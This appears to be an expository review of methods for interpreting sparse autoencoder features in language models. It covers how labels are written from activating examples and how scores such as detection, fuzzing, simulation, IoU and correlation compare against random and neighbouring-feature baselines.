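Kerrigan and colleagues recently trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles into four subjects. One feature activates most strongly on phrases about nuclear weapons, such as "the building of atomic bombs". Its activations reach about 3, and examples between 1.58 and 2.02 concern troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an Israeli report of a planned attack, and a threat from Pakistan. A reader who saw only the top examples would call it a nuclear weapons feature, but "international conflict" fits both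 groups.

For the Space Shuttle feature, the examples with the strongest activations name particular shuttles, such as Atlantis and Discovery. Examples with weaker activations mention the Huygens space probe and SpaceShipOne, but also include an article about someone being "shuttled" from place to place. The first two suggest that the feature responds to spacecraft more broadly, while the last looks like a response to the word "shuttle" itself. Weak activations of the same feature can therefore be evidence for a wider meaning or for a confusion between two meanings.

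### Noise or part of the computation

One view is that weak activations are mostly errors of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's vector may lie at a slight angle to the one that would separate the concept perfectly. Suppose the ideal encoder vector is (1, 0) and training produces (0.98, 0.2). With no bias, the input (10, 0), which contains a lot of the right concept, gets an activation of 9.8, while (0, 10), which contains only an unrelated concept, still gets 2. The top examples would then be accurate, and the weak ones would come from the small misalignment.

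Some of the weak activations may also have arisen because the number of active features is fixed. The SAE that Kerrigan and colleagues trained activates exactly eight features per token, so if five were enough to describe a token, three more would still have to activate.

Supporters of this view add that weak activations have less effect on the model. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's contribution to the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They therefore weighted the Arabic feature's activations by size and found that most of the total came from Arabic text, even though many weak activations were on unrelated tokens. They say that for larger models, the claim that stronger activations have larger effects relies on conjecture and heuristic arguments.

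Opponents reply that small effects can add up over many activations. In the two-topic case, the activations for A sum to 500 × 8 = 4,000 and those for B to 9,500 × 4 = 38,000, so B supplies 90% of the total. Even if importance grew with the square of the activation, B would supply 83%. Weighting by activation favours the top examples for the Arabic feature but not for this one, so whether it favours them depends on how a feature's activations are distributed.

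Later layers may also use a feature's weak activations. In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a commenter agrees that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but argues that it still does harm. The commenter imagines a later feature that adds the bridge feature to one for positive sentiment. Someone who understood only the bridge feature's strong activations could explain the later feature when the bridge feature was strongly active, but not when both features were weakly active.

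The post's compromise is to ignore activations below about half the maximum when interpreting a feature. In the two-topic case, the maximum is about 11, so the cutoff would be about 5.5. This would keep nearly all of the activations for A but only 7% of those for B. The display would then describe about a tenth of the feature's activations, which would be reasonable only if the rest had little effect. Testing this for a particular feature would require setting only its weak activations to zero and measuring how the model's output changed.

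Templeton and colleagues leave open several explanations for the weak examples. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence, or a feature might respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ones. In either case, the weak examples are part of the feature's meaning. They also mention interference between features, flaws in the SAE, and labels that slightly misdescribe what a feature does. These explanations lead to different predictions about a weak example. If activation strength represents confidence, making the text less ambiguous should strengthen the activation, whereas activation from a misaligned vector need not respond that way.

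### What a maximum can prove

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask what a user can infer about a unit from only the inputs that activate it most and least. They treat the unit as a function *f* that maps an input, with each entry between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The user knows those two inputs and their activations, and must predict *f*(*x*) for new inputs *x*.

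Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - m| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}, \qquad m = \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2}.$$

No prediction method can guarantee a largest error below half the unit's range. The main theorem is that, for any method and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the method's largest error is at least that big. This remains true even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, that it is piecewise linear, or that it is monotonic, meaning that raising the inputs never reverses the direction of its response.

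Suppose, for example, that *f* is a function of one variable that is 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. One such function rises steeply near 0.1 and is then almost flat. Another stays near 0 until 0.9 and then rises steeply. Both have the same extremes, but at *x* = 0.5 the first is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. A second theorem shows that the user cannot even tell reliably whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

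Even with stronger assumptions about *f*, the extremes may not determine it. They do if the user knows that *f* is a linear function of one variable, but two variables are enough to break this. The functions 0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ and 0.8*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.2 and the second 0.8. The displayed maximum, (1, 1), has both properties in full, so it doesn't show which one matters more. Knowing a limit on how fast *f* can change helps only if the limit is low enough.

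The theorems concern synthetic images that researchers optimise to activate a unit. Geirhos and colleagues argue in an appendix that the same reasoning extends to top dataset examples, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near those points. Showing more top examples therefore doesn't remove the problem. One advantage of dataset examples is that the network processes them as it does any natural input. In the first two thirds of the layers of the image network Inception-V1, synthetic images for a class produced activations hardly more similar to those from real images of that class than to those from images of other classes. But someone with access to a network can deliberately change its top examples with little change to its behaviour.

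These worst-case results prove that a misleading unit exists for every prediction method, but they don't show that training often produces one. A unit whose top example is a dog may well respond to dogs, but the example alone doesn't guarantee it.

A random sample can limit how common other topics are without any assumption about the shape of *f*. If 20 activating examples drawn at random all concern topic B, we can be 95% confident that other topics make up less than 14% of the activations in that dataset. This would be correct in the two-topic case, where A makes up 5%. If the 20 top examples all concerned A, they would not support a similar limit on how common B is.

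## Writing a label from examples and scoring it

Researchers choose examples that activate a feature, the explainer writes a label from them, and the scorer tests the label on passages the explainer has not seen. The score depends on the test passages and the scoring formula as well as the label, and some common choices give high scores to labels that are plainly too broad.

### From marked passages to a label

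Paulo and colleagues list the strength of each activation below each marked passage. Their instructions to the explainer include worked examples, one of which marks the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" and gives the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The instructions also tell the explainer to keep the label short and not to list several possible interpretations. The rule against several interpretations suits a feature with one meaning, but it forces the explainer to find a single theme even when a polysemantic unit has none.

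Changing the explainer made little difference once it was large enough. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those from Llama 3.1 70B, and prompting the explainer to reason step by step did not help. The choice of examples mattered more. Given only the top examples of one feature, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole activation range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the label written from them covered these too. This broader label gave 93% accuracy in classifying test passages, against 74% for the narrower one.

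A wider sample can also hide the pattern. The top examples of another feature were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label based on them was right 89% of the time. Given a random sample, the explainer wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. On average, though, Paulo and colleagues got better labels by sampling the whole range than by using only the top examples.

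### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023. The scorer reads the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *c*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}.$$

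Suppose a feature's true activations on the four words "they won't stop talking" are 0, 0, 6 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 3, 9 and 0. The correlation between the true and predicted activations is 36/√(27 × 54), or 0.94. Doubling every prediction would not change it, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

In detection, which is simpler, the scorer sees the label and five unmarked passages in random order, and answers 1 for each passage it judges to fit the label and 0 for the others. In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI describes drawing five activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, plus 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive. The score is the balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on the two groups. If the scorer gets 40 of the 50 activating passages and 18 of the 20 inactive ones right, the score is (0.8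 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens. All the passages activate the feature, but some have brackets around the wrong words, and the scorer judges whether the marked words fit the label. EleutherAI uses 70 passages, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. A scorer that accepted every mark would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. This matters because the researchers found, when they inspected the results by hand, that fuzzing "utterly fails" to identify the wrongly marked passages.

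The three scores for one label can differ sharply. Paulo and colleagues describe a label for verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The marked verbs fitted the label, but such verbs occur in many kinds of passages, so the scorer could not identify which passages activated the feature. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because predicting which parts of a link activate the feature is much harder than recognising a marked link.

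Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described particular passages, to see which score best matched human judgement. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection are also much cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features by detection with Llama 3.1 70B cost an estimated $588, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

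A scorer also has to decide how literally to take a label, and the instructions do not always make this clear. One worked example for detection has the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Its answer key marks a passage about a tackle and a guard as a match, but not one about a defensive end, although neither passage mentions a tight end.

A low score may reflect a bad label or a feature with no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these two causes by leaving out the label. A person or a language model sees five passages with marked words and has to find the one that does not activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features and were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A language model's accuracy on each feature correlated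 with theirs at 0.83. However, the odd passage out is usually unrelated to the others, so a reader can find it with only a rough idea of what the feature responds to.

### Recall, precision and the "pets" neuron

All these tests compare two lists, one recording where the unit is active and one recording where the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use this to put 19 earlier studies into one framework. They treat the activation as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Let TP be the number of inputs that activate the unit and fit the label, FN the number that activate it but don't fit, and FP the number that fit but don't activate it. Then

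$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP},$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. F1 ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU). Some papers treat the label as the truth and the activation as the prediction, which swaps recall and precision, so a reader has to check which convention a paper uses.

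These four measures need a cut-off above which the unit counts as active, such as the top 5% of activations. Correlation uses the activation values directly, so it doesn't need one.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the measures with six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets is active on the first three. Four possible labels get these scores:

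| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, and the other three pictures don't affect recall. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because they fit no picture that leaves the neuron inactive. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU, because IoU falls when a label is too broad or too narrow.

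### Corrupting a correct label

A good measure should fall when a correct label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures in this way. They started from the list of inputs that fit a unit's best label and corrupted it in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they removed each input from the list with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

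A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. The researchers ran the tests in eight settings with image and language models, which included hidden neurons, output neurons and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors). They also simulated ideal units that matched their labels exactly, and required measures to pass on those too. For a selection of the measures, the scores fell on these shares of the real units:

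| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Of the 18 measures, only the five marked "Yes" passed. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over every possible cut-off and requires a graded judgement of how well each input fits the label.

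Most of the failures come from rare units. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 passages and has a perfect label. Removing half of the label's 100 matches lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the label is still right about the 99,900 inactive passages. Every measure except recall passed the extra-labels test on simulated units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features are usually far rarer.

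Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random collections of pictures and got nearly identical results. The broader categories are closer to the mistakes an explainer is likely to make, such as writing "animal" when the right label is "pet".

They also checked the measures on units with a known meaning, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking the correct labels above the wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of a perfect 1, while recall reached 0.67. Passing the corruption tests is therefore a sensible minimum, but the tests do not expose one weakness of cosine similarity. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the cosine similarity, even though the pattern stays the same.

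### Why top examples favour broad labels

A common way to check a label is to show people the top examples and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so a label that is too broad can still score well. For the pets neuron, "animal" and "thing in a photograph" would both get perfect scores.

Adding random passages helps less than one might expect. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose this happens in 100 of 100,000 passages, 60 of them with "don't", and that the word "stop" appears in another 900 passages where the feature is inactive. Over the whole dataset, the possible labels score as follows:

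| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| "Stop" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.995 |

Nine in ten of the passages that fit the label "stop" are false positives, yet the label's balanced accuracy is almost perfect. It would therefore rank well above the narrow label under EleutherAI's detection scoring, while it ranks well below the narrow label under IoU and correlation.

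The choice of sample can make even a good measure unreliable. Simulation often uses a "top-and-random" sample, made up of half top examples and half random passages. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 of each. In the "stop" example, a random passage has a 0.9% chance of containing "stop" without activating the feature, so there is an 80% chance that none of the 25 does. In that case, the broad label gets the same score as the correct one. The narrow label would probably score lower, because about 40% of the top passages are likely to contain "won't". In the extra-labels test, the correlation fell for 99.9% of units with ordinary sampling but for only 60.3% with top-and-random sampling.

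Researchers use such samples because uniform sampling would be impractical. They would need about 100,000 passages to find 100 that activate this feature. Detection uses roughly 170 tokens per passage, so scoring one feature would take 17 million tokens. Researchers could correct the proportions by weighting the results by how common each kind of passage is, but the estimate of precision would still depend on the one or two random passages that contained "stop". Choosing inactive passages that resemble the active ones tests for breadth more efficiently.

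### Several labels for one unit

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the label "cats" has perfect precision but doesn't cover the cars. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives each unit five labels. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, groups them into five clusters by the similarity of their text, and has a language model label each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the unit most. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning received labels for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for indefinite articles.

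To score a label, the researchers had a language model write ten texts from it, and compared the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text written from the label activates the unit more strongly than a control text, so 0.5 is chance. For about 60 units per model, the averages were:

| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Earlier method, one label |
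|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates the gain, because the best of five attempts usually beats a single attempt. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' labels, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's real labels. The average of five is a fairer comparison. By that measure, a typical PRISM label does about as well as the earlier method's single label on GPT-2 XL and worse elsewhere.

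Five labels of ordinary quality could still be an improvement if together they covered more of what the unit responds to. These scores do not measure combined coverage, because each label is tested separately. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this form of AUC fails the missing-labels test, as does PRISM's second score, which compares average activations. A label that covers only one meaning out of five can get a perfect score on either. It would be better to join the five labels with "or" and compute the IoU of the combined label on existing text.

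The method is also limited by the examples it samples. In the earlier two-topic case, if the 10,000 activations were a neuron's values on an entire dataset, the top 1% would be 100 passages about topic A, and all five labels would describe A. The top quarter would include both topics. On GPT-2 XL, sampling from the top quarter gave the same AUC as sampling from the top 1%, so the wider range seems better. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that its labels depend on the dataset and may miss rare patterns.

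### Labels read from the vector

Another approach gives the explainer the vector itself, with no examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add a feature's decoder vector *v* to the internal vectors of a language model while it reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At each of the last four tokens of the prompt, the model's own vector *h* becomes

$$h' = h + 0.2\,n\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

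where *n* is the average length of the model's vectors at those tokens. The added vector is thus a fifth as long as a typical vector there. The model then completes the sentence with a label. It needs training to do this well, so the researchers fine-tuned the layers after that point on up to 48,000 pairs of features and labels.

Another language model judged whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. For the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, the labels agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 features that met the same quality standard as the training data. On two sets that met a stricter standard, agreement was 56.1% for 1,000 features from the whole dictionary and 80.5% for 200 features near its start. Labels from the same model without fine-tuning agreed 1% to 3% of the time. The trained model also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without further training, so it had not just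 memorised one dictionary.

Agreement is a lenient measure here because the judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, or that has a strong direct association with it. If the reference were "pet", then "dog" and "animal" would both count as correct. The score therefore cannot detect labels that are too broad or too narrow, which are the two errors that the corruption tests imitate.

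Training and evaluation also depend on examples, since the Neuronpedia labels come from top-activating text. Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features by hand and found that 155 had no coherent pattern in their top examples. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label, or 11.5% of the total. They therefore used a language model to keep only features whose examples were coherent and matched the label. This makes the training data cleaner, but the agreement figures then describe the features that were easiest to label from examples.

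In some cases the new label looks better than the old one. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's label is "forever", the word on which the feature consistently peaks. Meng and colleagues based this judgment on the feature's top examples. Some errors can be expected because the model takes only the decoder vector as input. Where this differs from the encoder vector, the label may describe the feature's effect instead of its trigger.

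He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use a similar design but add feedback from the feature. Their model first learns from Neuronpedia labels, then proposes several labels for each new feature. Another language model writes texts from each proposal, and the researchers record the highest activation that any of the texts produces. Further training makes the better-scoring labels more likely and the worse ones less likely. At one layer of each target model, texts written from the labels activated the feature at these rates:

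| Source of the labels | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default explainer | 21.0% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% |

The default explainer, GPT-4o-mini, is a much weaker model, so the comparison with Claude and GPT-5 is more informative. Claude also writes its labels from examples, and they already achieve most of the gain on the first two models. The measure also favours SAEExplainer because it resembles the training reward. On a separate score for how well a label captures activating inputs, SAEExplainer and GPT-5 were nearly the same for Gemma 2 9B, at 77.3% and 77.0% respectively.

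Still, the feedback corrects some clear mistakes. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as coding syntax related to web development, but text written from that label did not activate the feature. He and colleagues obtained a label about the programming language Dart, and text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6.

The first stage of training depends on labels written from examples, but the feedback comes from new text, which makes training less dependent on a fixed dataset. However, the reward is easy to obtain because only the highest activation counts. The label "stop" could receive full reward for the earlier feature if a single text contained "don't stop". The narrower label "stop after don't" could too, even if the explainer never discovered "won't".

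## Comparing labels with random baselines, similar features and rival labels

A label's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a scorer uses a label to tell passages that activate a feature from passages that don't, and is right 85% of the time. If labels for features in a random network score equally well, the result is weak evidence that the trained network has learned the concept in the label. And if the same label would score 85% for a hundred other features, it doesn't identify this one.

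### Features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. In the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and replaced the other matrices in the same way. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

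Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

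Random networks can produce features that are easy to label because they process identical tokens in the same way. Suppose the token "tasks" enters a layer as (1, 0), and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix whose first column is (0.3, −1.2). The result is (0.3, −1.2) every time the token occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature that detects it. In a real transformer, the surrounding tokens also affect the result, but apparently not enough to hide the token. In the control, tokens have no fixed vector for an SAE to detect.

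The example features fit this explanation. In random versions of Pythia-6.9B, one feature's top examples all had "tasks" as the active token, and other features had "small" or "trainers". The labels did not always make this obvious. One feature activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer said it represented nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that label might think the random network had learned an abstract concept.

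To measure how far a feature depends on single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activations over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is token *t*'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that activates only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks had features that combined high entropy with a high label score, meaning that they responded to many different words with something in common.

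The label scores also did not distinguish a poor SAE from better ones. Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE on Pythia-1B, with four active features per token. It reconstructed the network's vectors much less accurately than their usual SAEs, but its labels scored about the same.

The label "tasks" is correct for a feature that activates on "tasks", even if the network is random. But the result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that the network learned the labelled concepts in training. Heap and colleagues studied only one family of models, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

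Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained version's labels scored only slightly higher, but its features were much better at sparse probing, which uses a few features to predict a concept such as a person's profession. Part of this advantage comes from the networks themselves, since a classifier that used the full internal vector reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one. The random network scored higher on another measure, which tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact.

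*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how much each feature at a layer's output changes with each feature at the layer's input. These dependencies were always substantially sparser in trained networks than in networks with random weights. This suggests that training produces structure that label scores don't capture, because they treat each feature in isolation.

According to one commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers replied that the result is valid but partly due to the labelling method. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. This is a serious concession because people usually read a feature's label as a claim about the model.

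### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A second kind of baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
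- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. For each SAE, the researchers sampled 200 features and had GPT-4o mini write a label for each from up to 15 top examples. A second copy of GPT-4o mini then used the label to classify 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages. For one common SAE design, accuracy averaged 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. Accuracy was much lower with a frozen encoder, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

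Labels describe when a feature activates, which depends mainly on the encoder. The soft-frozen decoder baseline left the encoder free to learn, which makes its label result less surprising. The decoder could also move a fair distance. A vector that starts at (1, 0) can end at (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (0, 1). By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for labels, and training clearly improved on it.

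Still, almost a third of these features had labels that worked fairly well, even though a random encoder vector might be expected to have no describable meaning. Random directions in BERT also had coherent top sentences.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on measures that don't use labels. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for predicting the average vector every time. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature, where guessing gives 0.5. For the same SAE design, the averages over three training runs were:

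| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 |

The paper's claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and three layers, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons and significantly better concept detection in 21. In the other nine, three runs may have been too few to detect a real difference. The label scores come from a single run, so they can't be tested for significance in the same way.

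In a separate experiment, the researchers built artificial vectors by adding up a few of 3,200 known directions, so they could check which directions an SAE recovered. Some directions occurred much more often than others. Four types of SAE trained on these vectors each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Real networks may differ, since the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

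Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, use several training runs where possible, and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. For labels, this would mean reporting how much of a score such as 0.90 depends on training, instead of the score alone.

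### One label for many features

Even if a label beats every random baseline, it may fit many other features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often this happens in a public collection of 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand. The collection has 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", is used for 101 features.

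McCann uses information theory to express how far a label narrows down which feature it describes. Identifying one of *N* equally likely features takes log₂ *N* bits. If *n*<sub>a</sub> features have label *a*, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ *n*<sub>a</sub> bits. The labels therefore supply on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

Suppose four of eight features have the label "plural nouns", two have the label "she", and the other two each have a unique label. Identifying a feature without its label takes 3 bits. With the label, it takes an average of (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the labels supply 1.75 bits.

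For the real collection, the full amount is 9.50 bits, of which the labels supply 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The label "plural nouns" accounts for about a third of that remainder, since (101/722) × log₂ 101 is about 0.93.

The 82.1% figure may not hold for other dictionaries. The collection pools features from many layers of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers and four kinds of model component, so someone who also knows a feature's model and location has far fewer candidates. The researchers who labelled the features had selected them for a study of circuits, the groups of features that together carry out a task. The 15 most common labels cover 45% of the collection, and all concern the number or gender of nouns, pronouns or verbs. A random sample from one dictionary would probably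 be much more varied.

Some features within a single location do share a label, though. Ten features labeled "she" come from one layer and component, as do nine labeled "he". The count also misses some overlap because it requires identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels.

McCann expects automatic labels to have the same problem or worse, but did not test any. These labels are often longer, so exact matches may be rare even when two labels mean the same thing. The information measure would not detect such duplicates, because any difference in wording raises it. Adding a serial number to each label would raise the result to the full 9.50 bits, but the reader would learn nothing new about the features.

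Detection scoring cannot reveal shared labels, because it tests each label against one feature at a time. If two features activate on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score. As a remedy, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature *f*, it first finds the *k* other features that activate on the most similar sets of text. It then compares *f* with each of these neighbours *g* in turn:

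$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big].$$

Here *t*⁺ is a text that activates *f* but not *g*, and *t*⁻ is one that activates *g* but not *f*. Given the label for *f*, the scorer estimates the probability *J* that a text activates *f*. A score of 1 means the scorer always rates *t*⁺ above *t*⁻, and a score of about 0.5 means the label does not help.

Suppose *f* activates on plural nouns in algebra and *g* on plural nouns in biology. The label "plural nouns" fits "the roots of both equations" and "the cells in these tissues" equally well, so it would score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 1. Such a pair is plausible, since the people who labelled the real collection sometimes added notes like "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts" beside "plural nouns".

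With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann has not yet applied it to any SAE. The method cannot compare two features that always activate together, because no text activates one without the other.

McCann's less compute-intensive alternative divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. The score of a label shared by 101 features would drop from 0.95 to 0.009. This penalty seems too harsh when the features are in different layers, and changing one word in each label would avoid it entirely.

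### Inputs that activate a similar feature

Random inactive passages rarely expose a vague label, so a stricter test uses harder negatives, which activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers used both kinds of passage on 100 randomly chosen features from each of eight language models. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, took turns as explainer and scorer. The result is the probability that the scorer ranks an activating passage above an inactive one, so chance is 0.5. Averaged over the eight models, the results for ordinary SAEs were:

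| Explainer | Scorer | Random inactive passages | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Replacing random passages with harder negatives cut the labels' lead over chance by 30% to 40%. Much of their lead on random passages must therefore have come from identifying a broad subject, which a neighbouring feature might share.

The choice of passages can also change which SAE looks better. In several models, a few tokens have such large internal values that most of the variation between vectors lies along one direction. The researchers removed this direction before training a second SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. They then tested labels for the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. For GPT-2, the results were:

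| Explainer | Inactive passages | Ordinary SAE | SAE trained without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
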